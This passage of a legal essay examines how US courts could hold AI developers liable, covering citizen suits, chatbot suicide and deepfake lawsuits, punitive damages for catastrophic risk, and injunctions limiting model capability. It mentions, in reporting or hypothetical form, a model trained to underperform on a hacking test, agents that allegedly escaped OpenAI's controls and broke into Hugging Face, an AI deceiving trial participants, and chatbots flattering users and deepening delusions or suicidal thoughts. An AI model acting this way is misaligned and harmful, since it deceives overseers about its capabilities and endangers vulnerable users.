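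- A judge may order the developer to comply, impose penalties of up to $1 million a day, payable to the Treasury, and award legal fees.

Congress could copy most of a citizen-suit provision for AI from the Clean Air Act. Suits over missing licences would be the easiest to adapt. In the xAI case, the NAACP has to prove only that the plant was large enough to need a permit and did not have one, not how much smoke a turbine produced on a given day. An AI statute could similarly require a licence above a certain amount of computing power, the measure that California's and New York's statutes already use. The developer would know how much it had used, and a judge who doubted its account could order it to disclose the figure.

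Limits on what a model does are harder to write. A simple containment rule might work, such as one barring developers from testing agents' hacking skills on computers connected to the internet. If the allegations about OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are true, a judge could have found a violation of that rule without deciding how dangerous the agents were.

A limit on a model's test score would be less reliable than a limit on emissions of nitrogen oxides, which do the same damage per ton whatever instrument measures them. If Congress barred developers from releasing any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at a standard set of computer break-ins, a model that scored 4% might still score 20% when someone gave it better tools or more time. A developer could also train the model to do badly on that test. A citizen-suit clause would also need an equivalent of the Clean Water Act's monitoring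 reports, such as mandatory tests by a prescribed method with published results, because outsiders could not otherwise detect most violations.

A citizen-suit clause fails if the statute only tells developers to avoid "unreasonable risk". A judge would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision officials make in advance when they write a pollution permit. The case would be much like a negligence suit, except that the plaintiff might not have been injured.

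### Who could use the clause in federal court

Under *Lujan*, the words "any person" would not by themselves give anyone standing in federal court. Suppose a developer releases an unlicensed hacking model, and Elena Ortiz, the clinic owner in Sacramento, takes her patient records offline. She could compare herself to Curtis, who stayed out of the river in *Laidlaw*. In *Clapper*, the Court distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody disputed that Laidlaw was discharging pollutants, while the *Clapper* plaintiffs could not show that anyone was intercepting their calls. The developer's release of the model would be as undisputed as Laidlaw's mercury discharges.

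The comparison fails at the next step, because the mercury was going into the river Curtis wanted to use, while nothing shows that anyone has used the model to attack Ortiz's clinic. Everyone with a computer is exposed to a hacking model in some sense. A clinic whose security logs showed repeated attacks by that model would be in a position more like the nurse's. An association with several such members could sue for them, as the NAACP is doing.

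Ortiz might also have to show that this developer's violation caused her injury. In the ExxonMobil litigation, the West Virginia and Iowa attorneys general (2025) filed a brief on whether a plaintiff must tie her injury to specific violations or need only show an injury of the kind that such violations cause. Having to tie her injury to a specific violation would be a serious problem for Ortiz if several companies' models could have carried out the same attack.

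Under *Steel Co.*, a developer that failed to publish a safety report could also defeat a suit by publishing the report during the 60-day notice period. The public would have the report, but the plaintiff would have no case and recover no fees. A developer that released a model illegally could similarly withdraw it and release a successor. Congress could reduce this problem by defining the violation as the developer's conduct rather than the release of one model, and by copying the Clean Air Act's 1990 language on repeated violations. The plaintiff would still have to show that another violation was likely.

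A state legislature could avoid both the standing problems and the Article II objection by enacting a provision that lets uninjured people sue under state law in state court, at least until Congress preempted it.

### Whether such clauses are a good idea

Supporters see citizen suits as a backstop when officials do not act. Environmental Protection Network's *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (2026) argues that Congress never meant to let the executive veto them. The xAI case makes the argument for a backstop stronger for AI than for most industries. Mississippi wanted the data centres' economic benefits, and the federal government told the judge that it needed the company's product for military operations. A government that buys from a company it regulates has an obvious reason to overlook violations.

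One objection is that private enforcement makes the rules inconsistent. A company that has a regulator's written approval can still lose in court, and judges in different districts may read the same licence differently. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that a win for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval does not necessarily prevent a private suit. A reasonable compromise is to waive past penalties for a developer that relied honestly on official advice but still require it to comply from now on. Congress could also send all the cases to one court.

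Citizen suits could also lead to nuisance settlements. Suppose a developer files 20 incident reports one day late, and the maximum penalty is $1 million a day for each, or $20 million in total. A judge would probably impose far less, but the developer might pay a group $400,000 in legal fees to drop the suit, which would make nobody safer. Plaintiffs would also have reason to look for missing paperwork, which is easy to prove, instead of dangerous models. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government review proposed consent judgments before a judge approves them, which helps with settlements that end in a court order but not with private ones. An AI citizen-suit clause should probably also exclude trivial delays.

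The executive-power objection is the most likely to defeat a federal citizen-suit clause. The Justice Department accepts that Congress can let people sue for their own losses, as antitrust law does, and objects mainly to private plaintiffs seeking penalties that go to the Treasury. Congress could make the clause less vulnerable to this objection by dropping the penalties and offering injunctions and compensation, but the clause would then be weaker against a developer that stops breaking the rules as soon as somebody sues. Congress could instead let the attorney general dismiss any suit, as the government can when whistleblowers sue over fraud against it, but under that rule the Justice Department could have ended the NAACP's case in June.

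## Damages suits by injured chatbot users

A person already injured by an AI system may be entitled to damages under ordinary accident law, so she does not need a citizen-suit clause. Since 2024, users and families have brought dozens of such suits, mostly over suicides, delusions and violence that they blame on chatbots. Standing is seldom a problem, because a death or a stay in a psychiatric hospital is a concrete, personal injury that has already happened, so nobody has to estimate a risk. A child's death also injures his parents. In California, they can bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival claim for what the child could have sued for if he had lived.

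These plaintiffs have more trouble with the merits. They have to show that product liability law covers chatbots, that the chatbot's design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm. The company may also argue that a federal statute or the First Amendment protects what its chatbot wrote.

### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the coordinated cases

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. That October she sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. According to Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, the founders and Google also had to stay in the case. They said Google had to stay because Garcia had alleged that it gave Character.AI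 significant help while knowing about the dangers. In July Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 they agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case produced an influential ruling by one trial judge but no verdict or appeal.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had started using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it about wanting to die, and killed himself that April. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI weakened its protections twice. They say it replaced a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation" in May 2024, and removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. According to his parents, Adam's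 use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

The Raines' claims are strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, a survival action and a violation of the UCL. They want compensation and punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish. They also want an injunction that would require OpenAI to:

- verify every user's age, and require parental consent and offer parental controls for minors
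- end conversations automatically when a user discusses self-harm or suicide methods, and refuse questions about methods in a way users cannot get around
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- warn users prominently about psychological dependency, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

The plaintiffs also want OpenAI to delete models built without proper safeguards from conversations with Adam and other minors. OpenAI would probably resist this demand the most. Most of the other demands describe features that a judge could check.

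Seven more suits followed on a single day that November, four over deaths and three over users who survived. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' central allegation, that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not merge them, so each plaintiff must still prove their own case. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order paused every case until a new judge took over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had got as far as choosing the plaintiffs'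 lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1. It was still undecided whether ChatGPT is a product, 15 months after the Raines sued. OpenAI released many models in that time, so even a plaintiff with a clear injury may wait through several generations of the technology for an answer.

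### Products, defects and warnings

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. A service provider usually owes damages only if it was negligent. OpenAI has therefore described ChatGPT to the court as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

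Judges had already disagreed about what counts as a product in suits over social media. In 2023 one California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because a platform that connects people seemed more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product. Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* was similar to the federal judge's. She treated Character.AI as a product because Garcia objected to specific design features. This approach suits chatbots well, since a company can add an age check or a cut-off without changing the ideas the chatbot expresses. If Schulman disagrees, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

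California plaintiffs can prove a design defect in two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second way is unusually favorable to plaintiffs because OpenAI would have to justify its design choices, such as giving ChatGPT a long memory and a human manner. The Raines also allege that a safer design was available because OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

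National Law Review points out that plaintiffs may struggle to connect a chatbot's harmful answer to a specific design decision, because nobody programs its individual answers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that developers have no precise idea why a model chooses certain words over others. But this defence does little for OpenAI against the allegation that it instructed its chatbot never to quit a conversation, because somebody at the company would have written that instruction.

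A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that a warning would have changed what happened. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, says Mathias would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of the risk. OpenAI could reply that newspapers had been reporting the danger for months by then. Habib would answer that a teenager would see a warning in ChatGPT but not reports in the American press.

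### Causation, and victims who never used the chatbot

OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. The company told the court about his mental health and circumstances, and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer.

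Both sides can use the figure of 100 referrals, which suggests that the safeguards partly worked, but also that OpenAI's system detected a child in crisis more than 100 times and kept talking to him. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, because they regard it as the person's own decision. The families must overcome that reluctance, but they have better evidence than most plaintiffs, since the transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote and when. By contrast, Elena Ortiz, the clinic owner in Sacramento, might never find out which model a hacker had used.

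Some of the victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate is also suing, in federal court. A judge let that suit continue in April 2026, although OpenAI argued that the family's state case should rule it out (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

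In these cases the plaintiffs must also show that the company owed a duty to a stranger. OpenAI denies such a duty in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its motion). That argument looks weaker against the families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. They filed seven suits in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). A ruling for the families would help Ortiz if a hacker attacked her clinic, because she too would be suing over what another customer did with a model.

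### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for publishing information that someone else provided. Social media companies rely on it because their users write the posts. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so OpenAI would have trouble showing that the words came from somebody else. It could argue that every answer derives from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote, but newspaper articles also draw on other people's words, and their writers are still considered the authors. The defence would be stronger where a chatbot repeats text that a user or a website supplied.

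A First Amendment defence is more serious. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, holding that the Constitution protected the songs. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection, a judge could hardly award damages for their content or order the company to change them. Character.AI made this argument in *Garcia* on behalf of its users, who have a right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

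Even if chatbot output is speech, the families have a good reply. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone, whereas ChatGPT answered one boy who had told it about his plans. In California, encouraging a particular person to kill himself can be a crime, and the First Amendment does not always protect it. The families want ChatGPT ordered to refuse certain questions, which would dictate what it may write, but they also want age checks and outside audits, which mostly would not. Because *Garcia* settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

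### The suit over Grok's sexualised images

A proposed class action against Elon Musk's xAI concerns images rather than conversations. Four people are suing under pseudonyms in federal court in San José. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of them posted ordinary photographs on the social network X in the first days of January 2026 and soon found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had publicly posted altered versions. One woman found at least six. The plaintiffs say Grok produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors around that time. The fourth plaintiff, who does not allege that she uses X, says her father used Grok to sexualise images of her as a minor.

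The three X users can easily show a concrete injury, because publishing a degrading image of someone resembles harms that courts have long recognised. The fourth plaintiff's images did not appear on X, but she alleges that a relative made and kept abusive images of her. xAI might compare her to the people in *TransUnion* whose false alerts never left the company's files, but the comparison is poor because nobody read those alerts.

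Section 230 also looks like a weak defence to the claim that Grok made the images. A user supplied the photograph and the instruction, but Grok created the new picture. The defence might be stronger against any claim based only on X hosting what somebody else had posted.

xAI first tried to have the case paused and moved to northern Texas, where X's terms tell users to sue. The plaintiffs answered that one of them had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. In September the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three minors had filed another class action against xAI in California in March, seeking damages and an injunction under the UCL and laws against child sexual abuse material, as Law360's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026) reports.

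### Why the companies changed their products

All three companies added safeguards during this period, but lawsuits were rarely the only pressure on them.

| Date | Safety change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and tighter filters for minors | Garcia sues, and the press covers her case |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two more families sue, and Texas opens an investigation |
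| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering | Users complain publicly, but nobody has yet sued OpenAI over a suicide |
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls and then launches them | The Raines sue, the Federal Trade Commission starts an inquiry, and the Senate holds a hearing |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | California enacts its companion chatbot law, SB 243, and senators propose a ban |
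| January 8, 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's image feature | Reporters and foreign regulators object, and the class action comes later |

The Raines' suit is the one that most plausibly caused a change. OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress on the day they sued, and about a month later it launched parental controls, which the Raines had sought. By October it was also rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks in long sessions, according to its statement to Futurism. In that statement, OpenAI did not mention automatic cut-offs or outside audits, which would have further reduced its control over its product.

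Character.AI said it ended open-ended chats with minors because of news reports and questions from regulators. xAI's restriction in January came before the class action was filed, so the filing can't have caused it, although the company may well have expected lawsuits.

Lawsuits also helped create the political pressure. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, as did another mother, who described how Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated her son (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general followed Florida in suing OpenAI, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Litigation seems to have sped up OpenAI's parental controls and made legislators pay attention, but no court had ordered any of the changes in the table.

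### A past injury and an order about the future

The Raines want damages for Adam's death and an order that protects other children. A federal court would require them to show standing for each request separately. The main authority is *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons*, a case about police chokeholds.

Officers had choked Adolph Lyons after stopping him at night over a burnt-out tail light. He said he had not resisted and that the city let its officers use chokeholds on people who posed no threat. Five justices held that he could seek damages but not an injunction, because he had not shown that the police were likely to stop him again and that they would choke him again without provocation. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that nobody could ever prove he would be the next victim, so the city could keep its policy as long as it was willing to pay for the deaths and injuries. A rich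 AI company could likewise keep a dangerous practice and pay for the harm it caused.

Under *Lyons*, a bereaved family is poorly placed to seek an injunction in federal court. ChatGPT cannot hurt Adam again, and his parents' concern for other people's children is one that the general public shares. One of his three siblings might have standing, but only if the family could show that ChatGPT was likely to harm that child too. The Tumbler Ridge families already face this problem because they sued in federal court.

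The Raines sued in state court, where *Lyons* does not apply because it is a rule about Article III. They need only show lost money or property under the UCL, and they rely on the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI can argue that he received the service he paid for, like the tenants whose $41.50 application fees did not count. The Raines can answer, as the lockset buyers did in *Kwikset*, that the company misdescribed what it was selling. If they are right, a subscription of about $20 a month allows them to seek a public safety order that the parents of a child on the free version could not seek under the UCL.

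A current user has a better chance in federal court. Suppose a woman had delusions after months of talking to a chatbot, has recovered, and still uses it every day for work. She is still exposed to the risk, but the company would argue that she now knows the danger and can stop. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018). It let a woman who had bought falsely labelled "flushable" wipes seek an injunction because she wanted to buy them again if the label became true. The chatbot user could likewise say that she wants a safe version, but she would still have to show that the harm was likely to recur. That would be difficult if the company had replaced the model.

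The Grok plaintiffs are in an intermediate position. xAI argued that the Texas clause bound the three X users because they had kept their accounts active through June. Their active accounts also help them show that Grok could alter their photographs again, but the January restriction makes another alteration less likely.

An anonymous woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 may have the most convincing claim to an injunction, although she is not suing as a user. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. He was in custody when she sued but was about to be released, and she fears he will start again once he regains access to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she wants OpenAI to stop generating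 such reports about identifiable people, among other safeguards. Unlike Lyons, she can name the person who threatens her and explain how he would harm her. But OpenAI has suspended the accounts it identified, so she would have to show that he could easily open another.

### Weil's proposal to put a price on catastrophic risk

Even without an injunction, damages can make a company more careful if they are large enough, but they are a poor deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to buy a $100 million safeguard, even one that would remove the danger completely.

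In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive people into taking part, and some of them might fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their illness. Weil would add punitive damages for the chance that a system that deceives people in this way could have done something far worse. He also wants courts to treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

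In the example, the developer ignores $990 million of expected harm a year. If there is a 5% chance each year of a near-miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $19.8 billion ($990 million ÷ 0.05) would add $990 million a year to the developer's expected liability. The developer could pay an award of that size, and the risk of having to do so would give it good reason to buy the safeguard.

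A plaintiff who seeks higher damages because an accident could have been much worse avoids the standing problem that stops most suits over catastrophic risk, since the plaintiff has already suffered an ordinary injury. Hugging Face could seek such damages over the July 2026 break-in by arguing that the agents that escaped OpenAI's controls might have attacked a hospital or a power grid. These damages would also give AI companies a reason to prevent small accidents that resemble large ones before a disaster happens.

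Current law would not allow most of it. Weil recognises that punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct by a person, which a plaintiff may be unable to prove when a model misbehaves unexpectedly. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so if Hugging Face had lost $2 million, it could expect less than $20 million in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harming people who are not in the case, which would exclude nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. A new statute could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limits set by the Court, because those are constitutional.

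Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Judges in the tyre-pressure cases found that hard even with plenty of crash data. An overestimate could stop a useful product. A company could also avoid the question by settling generously with the victim of a near-miss.

### Harms too large to pay for

Weil's method has a more basic limit, because punitive damages can become unpayable too. Suppose the disaster is human extinction instead of a $10 trillion loss, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million. At the same odds of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $8 trillion a year, and the award after a near-miss would have to be about $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The method also fails if a catastrophe comes without a near-miss first, since there would be no earlier case in which a court could award damages for the risk.

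Weil proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay a claim would inspect a model before covering it and charge a careless developer more. But an insurer can also go bankrupt. Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry. This is plausible because an insurer can pay for a disaster only if it survives it.

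Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Federal law now requires plant operators to buy the available insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, but it caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. AI companies could ask for the same arrangement. Developers would still have a financial reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but they would pay nothing extra for damage above the cap.

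## What a court can order an AI company to do

People who fear a disaster too large for the threat of damages to deter can ask for an injunction instead. To issue one, the judge must think it is justified, even if they have proved that the company broke the law, and must be able to describe what the company has to do.

### The tests for an injunction

The federal test for a permanent injunction comes from a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A plaintiff must show that she has suffered an irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on a way of selling goods online. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeals court's view that an injunction should follow almost automatically. The trial judge then refused to grant an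 injunction against eBay, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents for money.

*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) sets the test for a preliminary injunction. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that she will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that an order is in the public interest. Lower courts had required only that irreparable harm be possible. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, reasoning that realistic training mattered more than any harm to the animals. AI companies could use the same reasoning, since the Justice Department has already told a Mississippi judge that the armed forces depend on Grok.

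Elena Ortiz, the clinic owner in Sacramento, has a strong argument that her harm would be irreparable, because money can't make leaked patient records private again. She has more trouble showing that this harm is likely to occur before the trial ends, as *Winter* requires, though a substantial risk of an attack may be enough to give her standing.

California's test is looser. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a school district near San Francisco had run out of money and planned to close six weeks early. The state supreme court upheld an order requiring the state to keep the children in school, because those six weeks would have passed long before any trial.

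The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco can't point to much harm they would suffer before trial beyond more staff time, so they need the judge to count the danger to the public. The companies will argue that a pause would harm them by letting competitors get ahead. OpenAI has said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But Anthropic has reportedly chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), which makes it harder to argue that a short delay would be intolerable, though a freeze until trial would last much longer.

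A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. Federal judges sometimes set a token amount for public-interest plaintiffs. California law requires a bond but exempts public bodies and allows judges to waive it for plaintiffs too poor to pay. If a freeze cost the five companies a combined $500 million a month and the trial were 18 months away, a bond for the full loss would be $9 billion. Even if a bonding company charged only 1%, the fee would be $90 million, about ten times what Public Citizen spent in 2022. A plaintiff who waits for a permanent injunction doesn't need a bond.

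The wording of a California order also affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. An appeal automatically suspends an order to do something new, but usually not an order to refrain from something. The state supreme court applied this rule in 2021 in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors*. A company could therefore suspend an order to install safeguards by appealing, but would have to ask a higher court to suspend a freeze.

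### Why the alfalfa growers lost their ban

A plaintiff can prove a violation and still lose the ban, as happened in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The US Department of Agriculture had approved alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. Farmers who grew conventional alfalfa sued because bees could carry the new gene into their fields. A trial judge agreed that the department should have prepared a full environmental study first. He cancelled the approval, barred the department from allowing even limited planting before it finished the study, and prohibited nearly all new planting nationwide.

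By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the department had broken the law. The justices agreed that the farmers had standing, because they had to test their crops for the gene. But seven of the eight justices who took part overturned both prohibitions. The department might have allowed planting only far from the plaintiffs' fields, which would have posed little risk to them. Cancelling the approval was also a milder remedy, and it already protected the farmers because nobody could plant the crop without approval. The department finished its study that December and approved the alfalfa again in January 2011.

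An AI company would use this case to argue that a judge must choose the mildest order that protects the plaintiff. The argument works well against a freeze if Ortiz is worried about her server, because safeguards might protect her. The argument is weaker if she can show that no known safeguard works. Unlike the farmers, she can't fall back on asking the judge to cancel an approval, because a company needs no licence to train a model.

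### Five possible orders

A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" data-security programme, because no judge could have told whether the laboratory was complying. The eight states that want OpenAI to ensure its models are aligned with human values may face the same objection.

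Vagueness also makes an order hard to enforce. The Supreme Court ruled in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a judge should not hold someone in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order covered the conduct. California courts generally require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they punish contempt. The ordinary punishment is a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each act. State and local officials can also seek up to $6,000 a day for intentional violations of an injunction under the UCL. These sums are trivial for a frontier AI company, but the threat of jail would presumably matter to its executives.

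The order should also fit the plaintiff's injury. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may order only what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Such an order may still help others if that is unavoidable. The Court gave the example of a neighbour ordered to turn down her music, which also benefits the other people living nearby. If Ortiz wins safeguards on a model, every other clinic will benefit too, and that should not count against her.

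| Order | Could the company tell what it must do? | Could a judge detect a violation? | Does it match the injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No models more capable than today's | Only if the order defines a measure | With difficulty, especially for unreleased models | Yes for catastrophe; too broad for a hacked server |
| No autonomous AI-led research | Not at the boundary between assisting and directing | Only with access to the company's internal records | Partly, if the danger is loss of control |
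| Specified security controls | Yes, if the order lists them | Often, from logs and tests | Yes for hacking; uncertain for catastrophe |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes if an audit is missing; less easily if it is incomplete | Indirectly, since an audit finds a danger but doesn't remove it |
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes if a document is missing; less easily if it is false | Mainly for someone who needed the information |

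The ban on autonomous research can be hard to apply because it can be unclear whether a person directed the work. For example, a researcher might tell an AI agent to improve some training code overnight, then approve 40 changes in ten minutes the next morning. Anthropic's new policy, which Landymore describes as a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, is easier to check. A judge could verify compliance from two dates and the record of who used the model, though two weeks is a modest delay.

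A judge could instead limit how much computing power a company uses to make models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which work would count towards such a limit. Westover and Sheffield admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather count too much work than too little. That is sensible for a voluntary commitment or a statute, but a court order would need a much more explicit list, because judges resolve doubts about what an order covers in favour of the company facing contempt.

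An order requiring specific security controls would best fit what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. A judge could order OpenAI to run its hacking tests offline and keep network logs for an inspector. This would disappoint the nonprofits, because it would not stop the company from building a more dangerous model.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor may see and publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A court could see such evidence by ordering the company to give the judge an unredacted copy under seal.

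Plaintiffs can ask for several orders at once. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida's September motion against OpenAI seeks a ban on new models and an end to both ChatGPT's use of first-person language and techniques that prolong conversations. A judge who found the ban too drastic could still grant one of the narrower requests. The state also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed a slowdown and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But a chief executive can support rules for every company without agreeing to a court order against his own.

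### How a judge would decide that a model is "more capable"

The nonprofits want to stop each company from building systems more capable than the best one it had on November 12, 2026. The judge would need to know what that system was, and it might be an internal model that the plaintiffs have never seen. She would also need a way to compare its capabilities with those of newer systems.

#### A benchmark index

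One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The order could forbid any model that scores higher than the company's best model as of the filing date. The index measures what finished models can do, which is what most people mean by capability.

The scores are uncertain, though. In data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a company's old model scores 160 and its new one 162, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points (roughly consistent with that interval), the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The chance that the new model is really more capable is then about 76%. That would meet a "more likely than not" standard but fall far short of proof beyond reasonable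 doubt. The gap would have to be almost 7 points for 99% confidence.

The judge could reduce this problem by banning only models that beat the old one by a margin of, say, 5 points. Running both models on the same questions would also help. But an overall score can hide the change that matters most to the plaintiff. A new model might be worse at history and much better at breaking into computers, yet have the same total score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

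#### Perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with perplexity as the yardstick. A judge ordering such limits would have to decide where the first one should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it, because, as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not specify any of these.

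Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a large body of text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability, p, to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

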